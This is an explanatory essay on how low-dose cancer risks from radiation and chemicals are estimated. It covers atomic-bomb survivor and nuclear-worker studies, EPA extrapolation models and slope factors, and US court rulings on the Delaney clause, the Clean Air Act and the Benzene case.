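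Recent analyses have cast some doubt on the straight line. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), which runs the study, reports that a 2025 summary of cancers from 1958 to 2009 found an upward curve for men and a straight line for women. If the true relationship curves upwards, a straight line fitted to the whole range of doses overstates the risk at low doses. *Analysis of Departures from Linearity in the Dose Response* (Little, Hamada and Cullings, 2025) estimated that a straight line generally overstated the low-dose slope by a factor of 1.1 to 2 for cancer deaths and 1.2 to 1.4 for new cancers. When the analysis included only doses below 500 mGy, though, the line appeared to understate the slope. The uncertainty was large in every case, and correcting even a twofold overstatement would still leave half the estimated risk.

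The doses are also in dispute. The standard estimates cover only the radiation released at the moment of the explosion and leave out fallout and radioactivity induced in soil and buildings. Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*, studied 43,056 Hiroshima survivors and inferred that these omitted sources gave men in some western areas more than 2 sieverts. A commentary on their work, *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, cites earlier estimates of 20 to 30 mGy, about a hundred times lower. If Ohtaki and colleagues were right, some people whom the main study counts as having low doses had high ones, and their cancers would be weak evidence about low doses. But they inferred the doses from the pattern of cancer deaths, which other differences between districts could also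 have produced.

### The nuclear workers

The survivors received their doses within seconds, whereas most people who work with radiation receive theirs over years. INWORKS, an international study of nuclear workers, addresses this difference. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States whose badges had recorded their exposure. Of the 103,553 who died, 28,089 died of solid cancers. The average cumulative dose among exposed workers was only about 21 mGy.

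The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray. On a straight line, this means about 5% for a worker with 100 mGy and about 1% for a worker with the average dose. Richardson and colleagues then repeated the calculation using only lower doses:

| Cumulative doses included | Increase in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
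| 0 to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0 to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0 to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0 to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The estimated slope in the workers' data gets steeper at lower doses, whereas a threshold would make it flatter. The curve for male survivors bends upward, so the two best sets of human data depart from a straight line in different directions. However, the evidence for a bend in the workers' data is weak, and the interval for the lowest doses includes both a large harm and a benefit.

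A modest difference in smoking could create or hide an effect this small, and INWORKS had no records of who smoked. Richardson and colleagues therefore looked for indirect signs of a problem. The increase was 46% per gray when they left out lung cancer, close to the original figure, and 43% when they also left out cancer of the lining of the lung, which asbestos causes. They also examined chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease strongly linked to smoking but not known to result from low doses of radiation. Deaths from it rose by only 12% per gray, with an interval that included zero. These checks make it unlikely that smoking or asbestos explains most of the result.

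The size of the risk is less certain. The increase was 20% per gray among workers hired before 1958, with an interval that included zero, and 122% among those hired later. Better badges may explain part of this sixfold difference, but Richardson and colleagues warn that the groups may differ in other ways. The risk was also lower among workers whom employers had flagged or monitored for radioactive material inside the body. The overall estimate is therefore more uncertain than its interval suggests.

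INWORKS also tests whether slow exposure is safer, a possibility raised by Caspari's experiment with flies in the 1940s. For male survivors exposed between the ages of 20 and 60, the comparable increase was 32% per sievert. The workers' figure was higher, though the two are statistically compatible, so there was no sign that spreading out the dose reduced the risk. Workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, had a risk per gray three to four times lower than in INWORKS, but their early doses are very uncertain. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) had earlier analysed data on 167,003 British workers and found that deaths from all cancers except leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert. INWORKS includes many of the same people, so this is not independent confirmation.

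### Where a threshold could still be

These are among the main human studies available to regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They make it hard to defend a threshold of 100 mGy or more for solid cancers as a group, because the workers' risk was already rising below that dose. There is weaker evidence that risk also rises below 50 mGy. The data on adults are consistent with either a threshold of 10 mGy or no threshold. Some kinds of cancer could also have much higher thresholds than others, since the combined cancer rate would rise with dose even if only some kinds became more common.

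Wojcik and Zölzer cite evidence at lower doses from a study of almost a million children who had CT scans. Cancers of the blood and lymph system were significantly more common among those who had received 10 to 15 mGy. One difficulty with such studies is that doctors sometimes order scans because of an illness that itself makes cancer more likely.

Jafarian-Dehkordi and Hoeschen report a 2018 review that graded the main low-dose studies by how well they supported LNT. Support was strong in 17%, moderate in 21%, weak to moderate in 31% and absent in 17%, while 14% were inconclusive. This is a reasonable picture of a field that leans towards LNT, but counting studies is a crude way to weigh them, because a study that finds no added risk may have been too small to detect it.

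The INWORKS result for doses up to 20 mGy has a wide interval. At the upper end, a dose of 20 mGy would raise the death rate from solid cancer by about 8%. If 20 in every 100 workers would otherwise die of solid cancer, that is roughly 1.6 extra deaths per 100, or 16,000 per million. At the lower end, the same dose would slightly reduce the death rate. The true effect may well be close to zero, but even the best data, with records on more than 300,000 people, cannot establish that.

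## How is a cancer risk calculated for a dose too small to study?

Scientists count tumours at doses high enough to cause them, choose a curve that fits the counts, and extend it to the lower doses that people receive. The shape of the curve at those lower doses is an assumption, and it largely determines the estimated risk.

### A virtually safe dose

In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Mantel and Bryan of the US government's National Cancer Institute warned that a rigid demand for zero risk could backfire, because people would come to accept a tumor-free result in 100 or 1,000 animals as proof of safety. They proposed naming a risk small enough to count as "virtual safety", and used 1 in 100 million as their example. The dose that carries this risk became known as the virtually safe dose.

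To find it, they placed each risk on a bell curve and measured its distance from the middle in standard deviations, or probits. A risk of 50% lies at 0, a risk of 4.5% at −1.695 and a risk of 1 in 100 million at −5.612. They then assumed that this position changes steadily with the logarithm of the dose:

P(d) = Φ(a + b log₁₀ d)

Here P(d) is the risk at dose d, and Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. The number a shifts the curve, and b is its slope, in probits for each tenfold change in dose. Slopes are 10 to 50 or more for ordinary poisons and about 3 for antibiotics. Mantel and Bryan set b at 1, expecting the true slope to be steeper on average, so that the real risk would fall faster than the calculated one as the dose fell.

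Suppose none of 100 mice develops a tumour at the tested dose. At the 99% confidence level that Mantel and Bryan chose, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%. Reducing that risk to 1 in 100 million requires a shift of 5.612 − 1.695 = 3.917 probits. At a slope of one probit per tenfold change in dose, the tested dose must be divided by 10^3.917, so the virtually safe dose is about 1/8,300 of the tested dose.

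If no tumours appeared in a test on 10 mice, the limit would be 1/190,000 of the tested dose, compared with 1/1,000 for the same result in 1,000 mice. A company that ran a small test would get a lower limit, which answers the worry that manufacturers benefit from poor experiments. The method also works when some animals develop tumours. For methylcholanthrene, a potent carcinogen, Mantel and Bryan calculated a dose of 0.00000009 milligrams per mouse, and accepted that this was virtually zero. *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* (1975) added better ways to allow for tumours that arise without the chemical, but kept the slope of 1.

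That slope is less conservative than it looks. On a probit curve, each tenfold cut in dose reduces the risk by a larger factor than the one before, whereas on a straight line each cut reduces it only tenfold. Lowering the risk from 4.5% to 1 in 100 million on a straight line therefore requires dividing the dose by 4.5 million. If risk is proportional to dose, as Crump and colleagues later argued for chemicals that add to an existing process, then 1/8,300 of the tested dose could carry a risk of about 1 in 180,000 instead of 1 in 100 million.

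### One hit or several

The one-hit model borrows the idea from early radiation biology that a single event in a sensitive target can be enough:

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q₀ + q₁d))

The sum q₀ + q₁d is the average number of hits per animal. Of these, q₀ would occur without the chemical, and each unit of dose adds q₁. If hits occur at random, the chance that an animal escapes them all is exp(−(q₀ + q₁d)), and every other animal develops a tumour. To isolate the chemical's effect, analysts calculate the extra risk, which is the chance of a tumour among animals that would otherwise have had none:

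extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) ÷ (1 − P(0)) = 1 − exp(−q₁d) ≈ q₁d

The approximation holds at small doses, where the curve is almost a straight line with slope q₁.

A one-hit curve can only flatten as the dose rises, so it fits badly when tumours are rare at low doses and then climb steeply, as bladder tumours did in the megamouse experiment. The multistage model, which follows Armitage and Doll's theory that cancer needs several changes in sequence, adds higher powers of the dose:

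P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + … + qₖdᵏ))

None of the q's may be negative. The added terms let the curve bend upwards at high doses. At doses near zero they become negligible, so the extra risk is again about q₁d, unless q₁ is zero.

High-dose tumour counts say little about q₁. The best fit may make it zero, while a few more tumours in the lowest dose group would make it positive, which would change the estimated low-dose risk enormously. The linearized multistage model avoids this instability by using the largest value of q₁ that is statistically compatible with the data, normally the 95% upper confidence limit. Toxicologists write this value as q₁* and use it as the slope:

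upper bound on extra risk = q₁* × d

Wilson describes the result as the steepest straight line statistically consistent with the animal data. EPA (1986) made the procedure its default, citing the argument about existing processes. According to *Risk Methods*, by the risk-assessment nonprofit TERA, EPA used its 1986 guidelines for almost all the cancer assessments in IRIS, its database of toxicity values.

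### From the point of departure to zero

In 2005 EPA adopted new guidelines that split the calculation in two. Common models give similar answers within the range of the data, down to an extra risk of about 1%, and disagree below it. EPA therefore fits a curve only to the observed range and stops at a point of departure, the lowest dose that the data support well. From there it draws a straight line to zero. (If scientists understand a chemical well enough to model how it causes cancer, EPA prefers to use that model.)

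The usual point of departure for an animal study is the LED₁₀, the lower 95% confidence limit on the dose that causes 10% extra risk. The slope of the line, called the slope factor, is then:

slope factor = 0.1 ÷ LED₁₀

Tests with about 50 animals per group can support a point of departure at a response between 1% and 10%, and larger studies of people can support one below 1%. If EPA starts from 1%, the slope factor is 0.01 ÷ LED₀₁. Setting the point too high ignores what can be learned about the curve from the lowest doses, but setting it too low makes the result depend on which model is used. The choice can even change which tumour looks more important for a single chemical. In the megamouse experiment, the curves for liver and bladder tumours cross between 10% and 1%.

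Here is an invented study, with the doses already converted to their human equivalents:

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Animals | Animals with tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 |

1. Fit a multistage curve with terms in d and d². The best fit predicts 3.1, 7.8 and 20.1 tumours in the three dosed groups, very close to the counts.
2. Find the dose at which this curve gives 10% extra risk. It is 36 mg/kg per day.
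3. Find the lowest dose at which 10% extra risk is still compatible with the data. This is the LED₁₀, and it is 21.8 mg/kg per day.
4. Divide 0.1 by 21.8. The slope factor is 0.0046 per mg/kg per day.
5. Divide the target risk by the slope factor. For one in a million, the dose is 0.00022 mg/kg per day, or about 15 micrograms a day for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms.

The linearized multistage model gives a slope of 0.0048 for the same data, so changing the method makes almost no difference here. But the newer method is easier to check because its extrapolation is a single visible line.

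Drawing a line down to a risk of one in a million is the same as dividing the LED₁₀ by 100,000. EPA also calculates its safe dose for antifreeze by dividing an animal dose, but it divides by 100. EPA considers the antifreeze dose unlikely to cause appreciable harm, whereas it considers that the carcinogen dose may still cause up to one cancer in a million people.

### Other curves through the same data

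Several other curves also fit the invented tumour counts. The table shows each curve's best fit and the extra risk it gives at 0.00022 mg/kg per day, the dose at which the straight line from the point of departure gives an extra risk of one in a million.

| Curve | Tumours predicted in the three dosed groups (actual: 3, 8, 20) | Extra risk at the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 4.9, 9.4, 17.0 | 0.9 in a million |
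| Multistage, with d and d² terms | 3.1, 7.8, 20.1 | 0.4 in a million |
| Squared term only | 1.8, 6.7, 22.0 | 3 in a trillion |
| Threshold at 10 mg/kg, then one-hit | 3.7, 9.2, 18.4 | None |

With 50 animals in each group, chance could easily explain the gap between any of these predictions and the actual counts. Yet at the dose in question, the one-hit curve gives a risk about 330,000 times that of the squared curve, and the threshold curve gives no risk. That dose is more than 100,000 times smaller than the lowest dose in the study, so small differences in the curves' shapes can change the estimated risk by a large factor.

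EPA acknowledged in 1986 that models which fit the observed data reasonably well can differ greatly at low doses, and that goodness of fit is a poor way to choose among them. *Application of Benzo(a)pyrene and Coal Tar Tumor Dose–Response Data* (2004) notes that data sets for carcinogens often have only three or four points. It applies an Australian method that fits a set of models to avoid the bias of relying on one. The method reveals disagreement among the models within the observed range, but it cannot show which model is right at doses far below that range.

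Two assessments of the flame retardant tetrabromobisphenol A show how much the result depends on the method of extrapolation. Both used the same data on uterine tumours, and their points of departure, 103 and 127 mg/kg per day, differed by only about 20%. One used a slope factor and arrived at 0.22 milligrams a day for a risk of 1 in 100,000. The other, *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* (2018), assumed a threshold and arrived at 20 milligrams a day, about 90 times as much.

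### Benzene in air

Benzene is an unusually favourable case because there are data on people. EPA's *Benzene; CASRN 71-43-2* (1988), whose cancer estimate for air dates from a 1998 revision, relies on a study of 1,165 men who worked with benzene in making Pliofilm, a rubber film. Nine of them died of leukaemia, compared with about 2.7 expected. The dose is the weakest part of the evidence, because nobody measured benzene in the air of these plants before 1946. Later researchers had to reconstruct the men's exposure, and they disagreed about it.

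The statistician Kenny Crump made 96 risk calculations from this one group of workers, varying the type of disease, the exposure estimates and the shape of the curve. For lifetime exposure to one part per million of benzene, or about 3,200 micrograms per cubic metre, the results ran from 86 to 25,000 cancers per million people, a nearly 300-fold range. EPA judged that scientists did not know enough about how benzene causes leukaemia to choose among the shapes, so it used a straight line by default. This narrowed the range to between 7,100 and 25,000 per million, depending on the exposure estimates used, because a higher estimate of the men's exposure implies that each unit of benzene did less harm.

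Dividing by 3,200 gives EPA's unit risk for benzene, which is between 2.2 and 7.8 per million for each microgram per cubic metre. The concentration that corresponds to any chosen risk is then:

concentration = chosen risk ÷ unit risk

For a risk of one in a million, the higher unit risk gives 1 ÷ 7.8 = 0.13 micrograms per cubic metre, and the lower one gives 1 ÷ 2.2 = 0.45. On a straight line, accepting ten times the risk allows ten times the concentration:

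| Excess lifetime risk | Benzene, if the unit risk is 7.8 per million | Benzene, if the unit risk is 2.2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.13 µg/m³ | 0.45 µg/m³ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 µg/m³ | 4.5 µg/m³ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 µg/m³ | 45 µg/m³ |

Choosing which row to aim for is a policy decision outside the calculation. It changes the permitted concentration 100-fold, whereas the dispute about the workers' exposure changes it only 3.5-fold.

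Unlike most unit risks, benzene's is also a range of best estimates. EPA considers every value in the range equally plausible and says the true risk could be higher or lower. It could be higher because the body's output of benzene's toxic breakdown products levels off above about 25 parts per million, so each unit of benzene may do more harm at low concentrations than at the high ones in the study. EPA estimates that the data and the environmental levels of interest differ by a factor of only 20 to 60, which makes a straight-line extrapolation much easier to defend than one that spans a factor of 100,000.

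### Why the true risk may be zero

For most other chemicals the result is an upper bound, partly because the calculation starts from a confidence limit. In the invented study, the best estimate of the dose that causes 10% extra risk was 36 mg/kg per day, but the line starts at the lower confidence limit of 21.8, so it is about 1.7 times steeper than a line from the best estimate. A straight line also lies above any curve that bends upwards from zero to the same point. When several data sets are available, EPA has generally given the most weight to the most sensitive animals.

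EPA called the linearized multistage result a plausible upper limit and warned that the true risk "may be as low as zero". Since the data cannot rule out a threshold, the risk from the invented chemical at 0.00022 mg/kg per day should be reported as a range from zero to one in a million.

If ten million people each receive that dose, the calculation gives an upper bound of ten cancers, and there may be none. Wilson complains that people sometimes misuse such upper bounds as estimates of how many will fall ill. An upper bound can show that a risk is small enough to ignore, but it is a poor basis for estimating a death toll or comparing a regulation's costs with its benefits.

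The bound is also not guaranteed, because the confidence limit allows for chance in one experiment but not for the possibility that the animals are a poor guide to people or that the curve is supralinear. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) gave mice a single dose of a skin carcinogen and then treated some of them with a second substance that promotes tumours. Among the mice given both substances, cutting the carcinogen dose 30-fold reduced the effect only threefold. A straight line drawn from the larger doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more. Stenbäck and colleagues thought a straight line could still be reasonable for continuous exposure to non-toxic doses, which is closer to what regulators usually deal with.

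### Why agencies choose their assumptions in advance

If the data cannot identify the right curve, an agency has to choose one. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, an influential 1983 report from the National Research Council, recommended written guidelines containing default assumptions for scientific questions that the evidence does not settle. It defined a default as the option that seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

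The council argued that estimating these risks requires policy judgements because science often leaves several plausible ways to get from the data to a risk. Guidelines free of policy could only list those options. According to the National Academies, the most important feature of guidelines is that an agency chooses its assumptions once, rather than separately for each substance, so companies can predict what it will do. The council also wanted agencies to state which parts of an assessment were science and which were policy, so that nobody could present a policy choice as a scientific conclusion.

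In 1994 another committee warned, in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, that without uniform guidelines, officials could pick whichever model suited the regulation they already thought politically feasible. It also pointed out that a default determines who bears the burden of persuasion. Under EPA's rules at the time, a company that wanted a threshold for its chemical had to produce adequate evidence of one, while EPA did not have to show there was none. The committee supported defaults but criticised EPA for not explaining clearly why it had chosen its own or what evidence would justify departing from them.

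These are good reasons to have a default, but they do not favour a straight line over any other curve. An agency that always assumed a squared curve would be just as consistent and predictable. Choosing the line also requires judging that overstating a risk is better than understating it. EPA made that judgement in the 1970s and restates it in its 2005 guidelines. In the newer guidelines, EPA also asks analysts to examine all the evidence on a chemical first and to use a default only where a gap remains, which makes it easier to abandon the line for some chemicals.

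Many specialists also accept the line on scientific grounds. According to a 2008 *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* on low-dose extrapolation, almost all participants preferred a linear, no-threshold approach. They also wanted to stop using separate methods for cancer and other harms, and to choose models according to how a substance causes damage and how much people vary.

### Stacked caution and missing risks

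Critics object that the effects of cautious choices multiply. An analyst may use an unusually susceptible strain of animal, pick the largest of several slope factors and draw a straight line across several orders of magnitude. EPA itself lists all three as features that tend to overstate risk. If each overstated it threefold, the final figure would be 27 times too high. Statistical bounds also compound. If an analyst multiplies three independent, equally uncertain factors with lognormal uncertainties, each set at its 95th percentile, the true value has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the product. A regulator who wanted 95% protection would get about 99.8%.

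Defenders reply that the calculation also omits some risks. EPA says that a slope factor generally represents an upper bound on the average person's risk, not the risk of someone highly susceptible, and it calculates the bound without data on susceptibility. It also says that estimates tend to understate risk when the study started after a sensitive stage of early life, when the subjects were healthy adult workers, or when the analyst counted only some of the tumour types that appeared. Averaging a short exposure over a lifetime can understate the risk by a factor of two to five, though it can also overstate it.

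A slope factor also doesn't account for combined exposures, because it describes one chemical and often only one route into the body. EPA's estimate for benzene in drinking water covers only the benzene that people swallow, and EPA warns that a safe concentration would also have to allow for vapour from the water and absorption through the skin. If a person is exposed to 30 carcinogens, each at a dose that carries a risk of one in a million, and the risks simply add up, the total risk is 30 in a million.

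This disagreement divided the 1994 committee. Adam Finkel, one of its members, argued for "plausible conservatism", which means using scientifically respectable models that are unlikely to seriously understate a risk. Roger McClellan and Warner North argued that assessments should reflect current scientific understanding. The members could not agree and concluded that the choice ultimately depended on policy, so the National Academies published both positions as appendices.

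The two sets of errors do not reliably cancel out. Most of the omissions that EPA lists would probably change an estimate by a modest factor, but a wrong curve can overstate a risk by a factor of hundreds of thousands, or show a risk where none exists. Overstatement is therefore the larger danger when the curve is unknown and the estimate is extrapolated far below the doses studied. If a chemical's low-dose risk is in fact proportional to dose, the omissions matter more, and the official figure may be too low for a susceptible person.

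EPA encourages analysts to report a central estimate with the upper and lower bounds, so decision-makers can see how much caution is built into the figure. This helps with uncertainty about the data, but much less with uncertainty about the curve, because each curve has its own central estimate. For the invented chemical, the central estimate of the low-dose risk is 0.9 in a million on the one-hit curve and 3 in a trillion on the squared curve, and averaging the two would not make either more likely to be true.

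## Why could laws that required safety not be applied as written?

Congress wrote its main safety laws in words that suit poisons with thresholds. Taken literally, the air pollution law of 1970 would have closed much of American heavy industry, because many of its processes release carcinogens with no known threshold. The food and cosmetics law, read the same way, banned a dye with a calculated cancer risk of one in 19 billion. Judges refused to read the air law literally but enforced the ban on the dye, mainly because Congress had worded the two laws differently.

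### The wording of the laws

The Delaney clause of 1958 bars any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress added a similar clause for colours in 1960. Under it, a dye that induces cancer in people or animals "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed", and manufacturers may use only dyes that the FDA lists. Neither clause mentions the dose or the size of the risk.

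The Clean Air Act of 1970 has two safety standards. Section 109 requires EPA to limit the concentration of common pollutants, such as ozone and soot, in outdoor air so as to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Section 112 requires emission limits for hazardous pollutants, which can cause death or serious illness, to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". The Act does not define either phrase. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to EPA's national air standards, interpreted "ample margin of safety" in a water pollution law. It took "ample" to mean a larger margin than "adequate", but said EPA still had great latitude.

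The idea of a safety margin came from engineering. Thompson (1979), in *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, traces it to a 1969 mine safety law, which required hoist cables strong enough for a full load with "a proper margin of safety". Engineers can test how much cables vary in strength and choose a margin to match. For a pollutant, the margin is the gap between the legal limit and the lowest harmful dose. If every dose does some harm, there is no harmless level from which to measure that gap.

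### What Congress believed about thresholds

When Congress extended the Delaney clause to colours, it relied on the view that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, told a House committee that scientists should judge whether a substance causes cancer, but that beyond this "the limits of judgment have been reached" (quoted in *Public Citizen v. Young*, D.C. Circuit, 1987). Other witnesses said that safe levels could be established, and some wanted FDA to be able to permit minute amounts that a group of scientists thought probably harmless. The committee rejected these proposals because they would weaken the clause. Flemming promised to ask Congress for more discretion if science ever provided a sound basis for setting limits.

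The 1970 air law implied that thresholds existed, since a margin of safety normally presupposes one. Yet its main Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie of Maine, had reason to doubt this. At a hearing that year, he asked John Middleton, who headed the federal air pollution agency, whether EPA could set a standard at a level with no effects. Middleton replied, as quoted by Thompson, that identifying such a level was "very likely not possible". He suggested setting the limit somewhat below the lowest level at which researchers had seen harm. Middleton was talking about what could be known, and did not say that there were no thresholds.

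Muskie went further in 1977, when Congress was amending the Act. At a hearing on 11 February, he said that the Act assumed a threshold "although we knew at the time it was inaccurate" (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Clean air act amendments of 1977*, 1977). Coglianese and Marchant quote this remark in *Limits of Science in Setting Risk Standards* (2004). On 8 June, he told Senator Jake Garn of Utah that "there is no threshold health effect" (Congressional Record, 1977). He added that absolute protection would require zero emissions, which was impossible in areas where the air was already dirty.

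These remarks are limited evidence about 1970 because Muskie was looking back seven years. In June he was also arguing that areas with clean air needed more protection than the existing standards gave them, and he was discussing the section 109 standards, not the section on hazardous pollutants. But Middleton's testimony supports his claim to have known of the problem, and by 1977 others in Congress knew of it too. A House report that year called the safe threshold "at best, a necessary myth". It also dismissed a standard of zero as impractical because such a standard would ignore all economic and social consequences.

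In 1977, Congress nevertheless left the wording of section 109 unchanged and gave EPA no guidance on how to justify a limit above zero. It even repeated the phrase "ample margin of safety" in a new part of section 112. Ignorance may explain some of the votes in 1970, but it cannot explain why Congress later kept the wording.

### EPA's choices for vinyl chloride

EPA faced this problem in 1975, when it proposed a limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. Vinyl chloride causes liver angiosarcoma, a rare cancer, and EPA described the gas as "an apparent non-threshold pollutant". The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) sets out the reasoning that followed.

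EPA could have prohibited all emissions, the only limit that would offer absolute safety. It considered such a ban "neither desirable nor necessary" because the ban could close an entire industry to remove a risk of unknown size. In 1979 EPA listed the activities outside the plastics industry that zero emissions of no-threshold pollutants would end: generating electricity from coal or nuclear energy, making steel, mining or refining almost any mineral, making synthetic organic chemicals, and refining or selling petroleum products.

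EPA instead read section 112 as allowing it to require the best available control technology when a ban would close an industry at a cost grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The section's instruction for setting emission limits mentions neither technology nor cost. The standard EPA issued in October 1976 was expected to cut emissions by 95%.

EPA could also have named a risk low enough to accept. Section 112 gave no figure, but EPA had estimates it could have used to set one. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. Cutting this by 95% would leave at most about one case a year, or an average lifetime risk of roughly 15 in a million. EPA could have argued that this was acceptable, but it never said whether the remaining risk was significant or how it related to an ample margin of safety.

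EPA had already taken a similar approach to asbestos, for which its scientists had identified no safe level. It required demolition crews to wet old buildings to keep fibres out of the air, but suspended the requirement in freezing weather because the water made footing dangerous. Dry buildings would release more fibres, but EPA asserted that the public would still have an ample margin of safety. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1977. Thompson objects that the court judged the margin by which controls were available, when it was supposed to judge it by distance from harm. The exception was sensible because it protected the workers, but EPA's explanation for it was not believable.

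### The vinyl chloride ruling

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued over the 1976 vinyl chloride standard, arguing that section 112 allowed EPA to consider only health. In a settlement, EPA agreed to propose stricter limits and adopt zero emissions as an eventual goal. In 1977 it proposed cutting a limit of 10 parts per million to 5. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in January 1985, saying that some of the costs were unreasonable and that no technology had been shown to do consistently better than the existing standard.

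Another campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), challenged the withdrawal. It argued that if EPA could not find a harmless level, it had to set the limit at zero. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA in an opinion by Robert Bork. The panel accepted that the agency could rely on cost and feasibility. Eleven judges of the same court then reheard the case and ruled against EPA in July 1987, in an opinion also written by Bork.

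The full court rejected both NRDC's demand for zero emissions and EPA's method. Under its ruling, EPA must first decide what level of emissions is safe, considering only the risk to health and not cost or technology. A safe level can carry some risk, so the agency has to decide which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". If it finds no acceptable level above zero, the limit has to be zero.

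EPA then decides how much further to go to provide an ample margin. At this step it can allow for scientific uncertainty and consider cost and feasibility, but cost cannot justify a limit above the safe level. Suppose EPA judges that 5 parts per million is safe. If plants can readily achieve 2, EPA may require 2. If they can achieve only 8, they still have to meet 5 or shut down.

In court, a judge asked about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly more than it was worth. On this view, a limit could provide an "ample margin of safety" even though people exposed at that level would almost certainly be harmed.

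One difficulty with the ruling is that people usually judge a risk partly by what they get in return for it. The court's examples of acceptable risks, driving a car and breathing city air, came from an earlier Supreme Court opinion. People accept these risks largely because cars and cities are useful. But regulators can compare a pollutant's risk with everyday risks without considering what it would cost a particular industry to reduce its emissions, and the court excluded only those costs from the first decision.

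Bork's opinion did not say how large an acceptable risk could be, and it also let EPA use a different method if the agency found one that removed enough of the scientific uncertainty. EPA spent the next two years choosing a figure. By then the dispute had held up regulation for years. Marchant and Brownell (1989) wrote in *Vinyl Chloride* that few provisions of environmental law had caused more confusion than section 112. In *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992) quote testimony from 1989 that EPA had set standards for only seven carcinogenic air pollutants, and for only some of their industrial sources. The witness, David Doniger, had argued NRDC's case and so was not neutral, but the small number of standards is not in doubt.

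### Significant risk in the workplace

Bork took the principle that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" from the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. OSHA had cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. The Occupational Safety and Health Act required it to protect workers from serious harm "to the extent feasible". OSHA presumed that carcinogens had no safe level, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve. It did not estimate how many cancers the change would prevent.

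The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices relied on another part of the Act, which defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment. They reasoned that OSHA could not make workplaces safe unless they were unsafe, so the agency had to show that the existing limit left a significant risk before tightening it. They were unwilling to assume that Congress had given the agency "unprecedented power over American industry" without a clear instruction to that effect.

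William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the agency. Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of ignoring the Act's plain meaning to impose its own views about regulation. But Coglianese and Marchant quote the plurality as replying "We agree" to Marshall's statement that facts alone cannot determine whether a risk is tolerable.

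The Benzene and vinyl chloride decisions define safety in the same way but use the definition for different purposes. In the Benzene case, OSHA must prove a significant risk before it can protect workers further, which restrains the agency and benefits industry. In the vinyl chloride case, the definition protects the public because EPA may not allow more than an acceptable risk, however much it costs to meet that limit.

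The burden on OSHA could have been impossible to meet, because no study can measure a very small cancer risk directly. The plurality eased it by allowing OSHA to use cautious assumptions about carcinogens, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. OSHA could therefore use a straight line drawn down from high doses as evidence of a significant risk, but not the mere statement that no dose is safe. Rosenthal and colleagues say that OSHA took up numerical risk assessment reluctantly, under pressure from the courts, and that some commentators regard the requirement as an obstacle to regulation. That worry is reasonable when there are few data on a chemical, but it was less persuasive for benzene, whose effects on workers scientists had studied for decades.

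### Dyes with tiny calculated risks

In August 1986 FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the outside of the body. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had calculated that users' lifetime cancer risk was at worst one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that the Delaney clause, applied literally, would forbid the approvals, and that in the past it would probably have refused them without further discussion.

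FDA relied on the legal principle of *de minimis*, which holds that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Richard Cooper, the agency's former chief counsel, describes this move as a logical but debatable extension of methods that FDA had been developing since the early 1970s. As the agency became more familiar with numerical risk assessment, it became more confident about using the results to make decisions.

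Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and won in October 1987, three months after the vinyl chloride ruling. Two of the three judges, Stephen Williams and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, had also heard that case. Williams, who wrote the opinion, accepted FDA's risk figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. He even said that they would count as acceptable under the Clean Air Act. Yet the judges concluded, "with some reluctance", that the Delaney clause had no exception for such risks.

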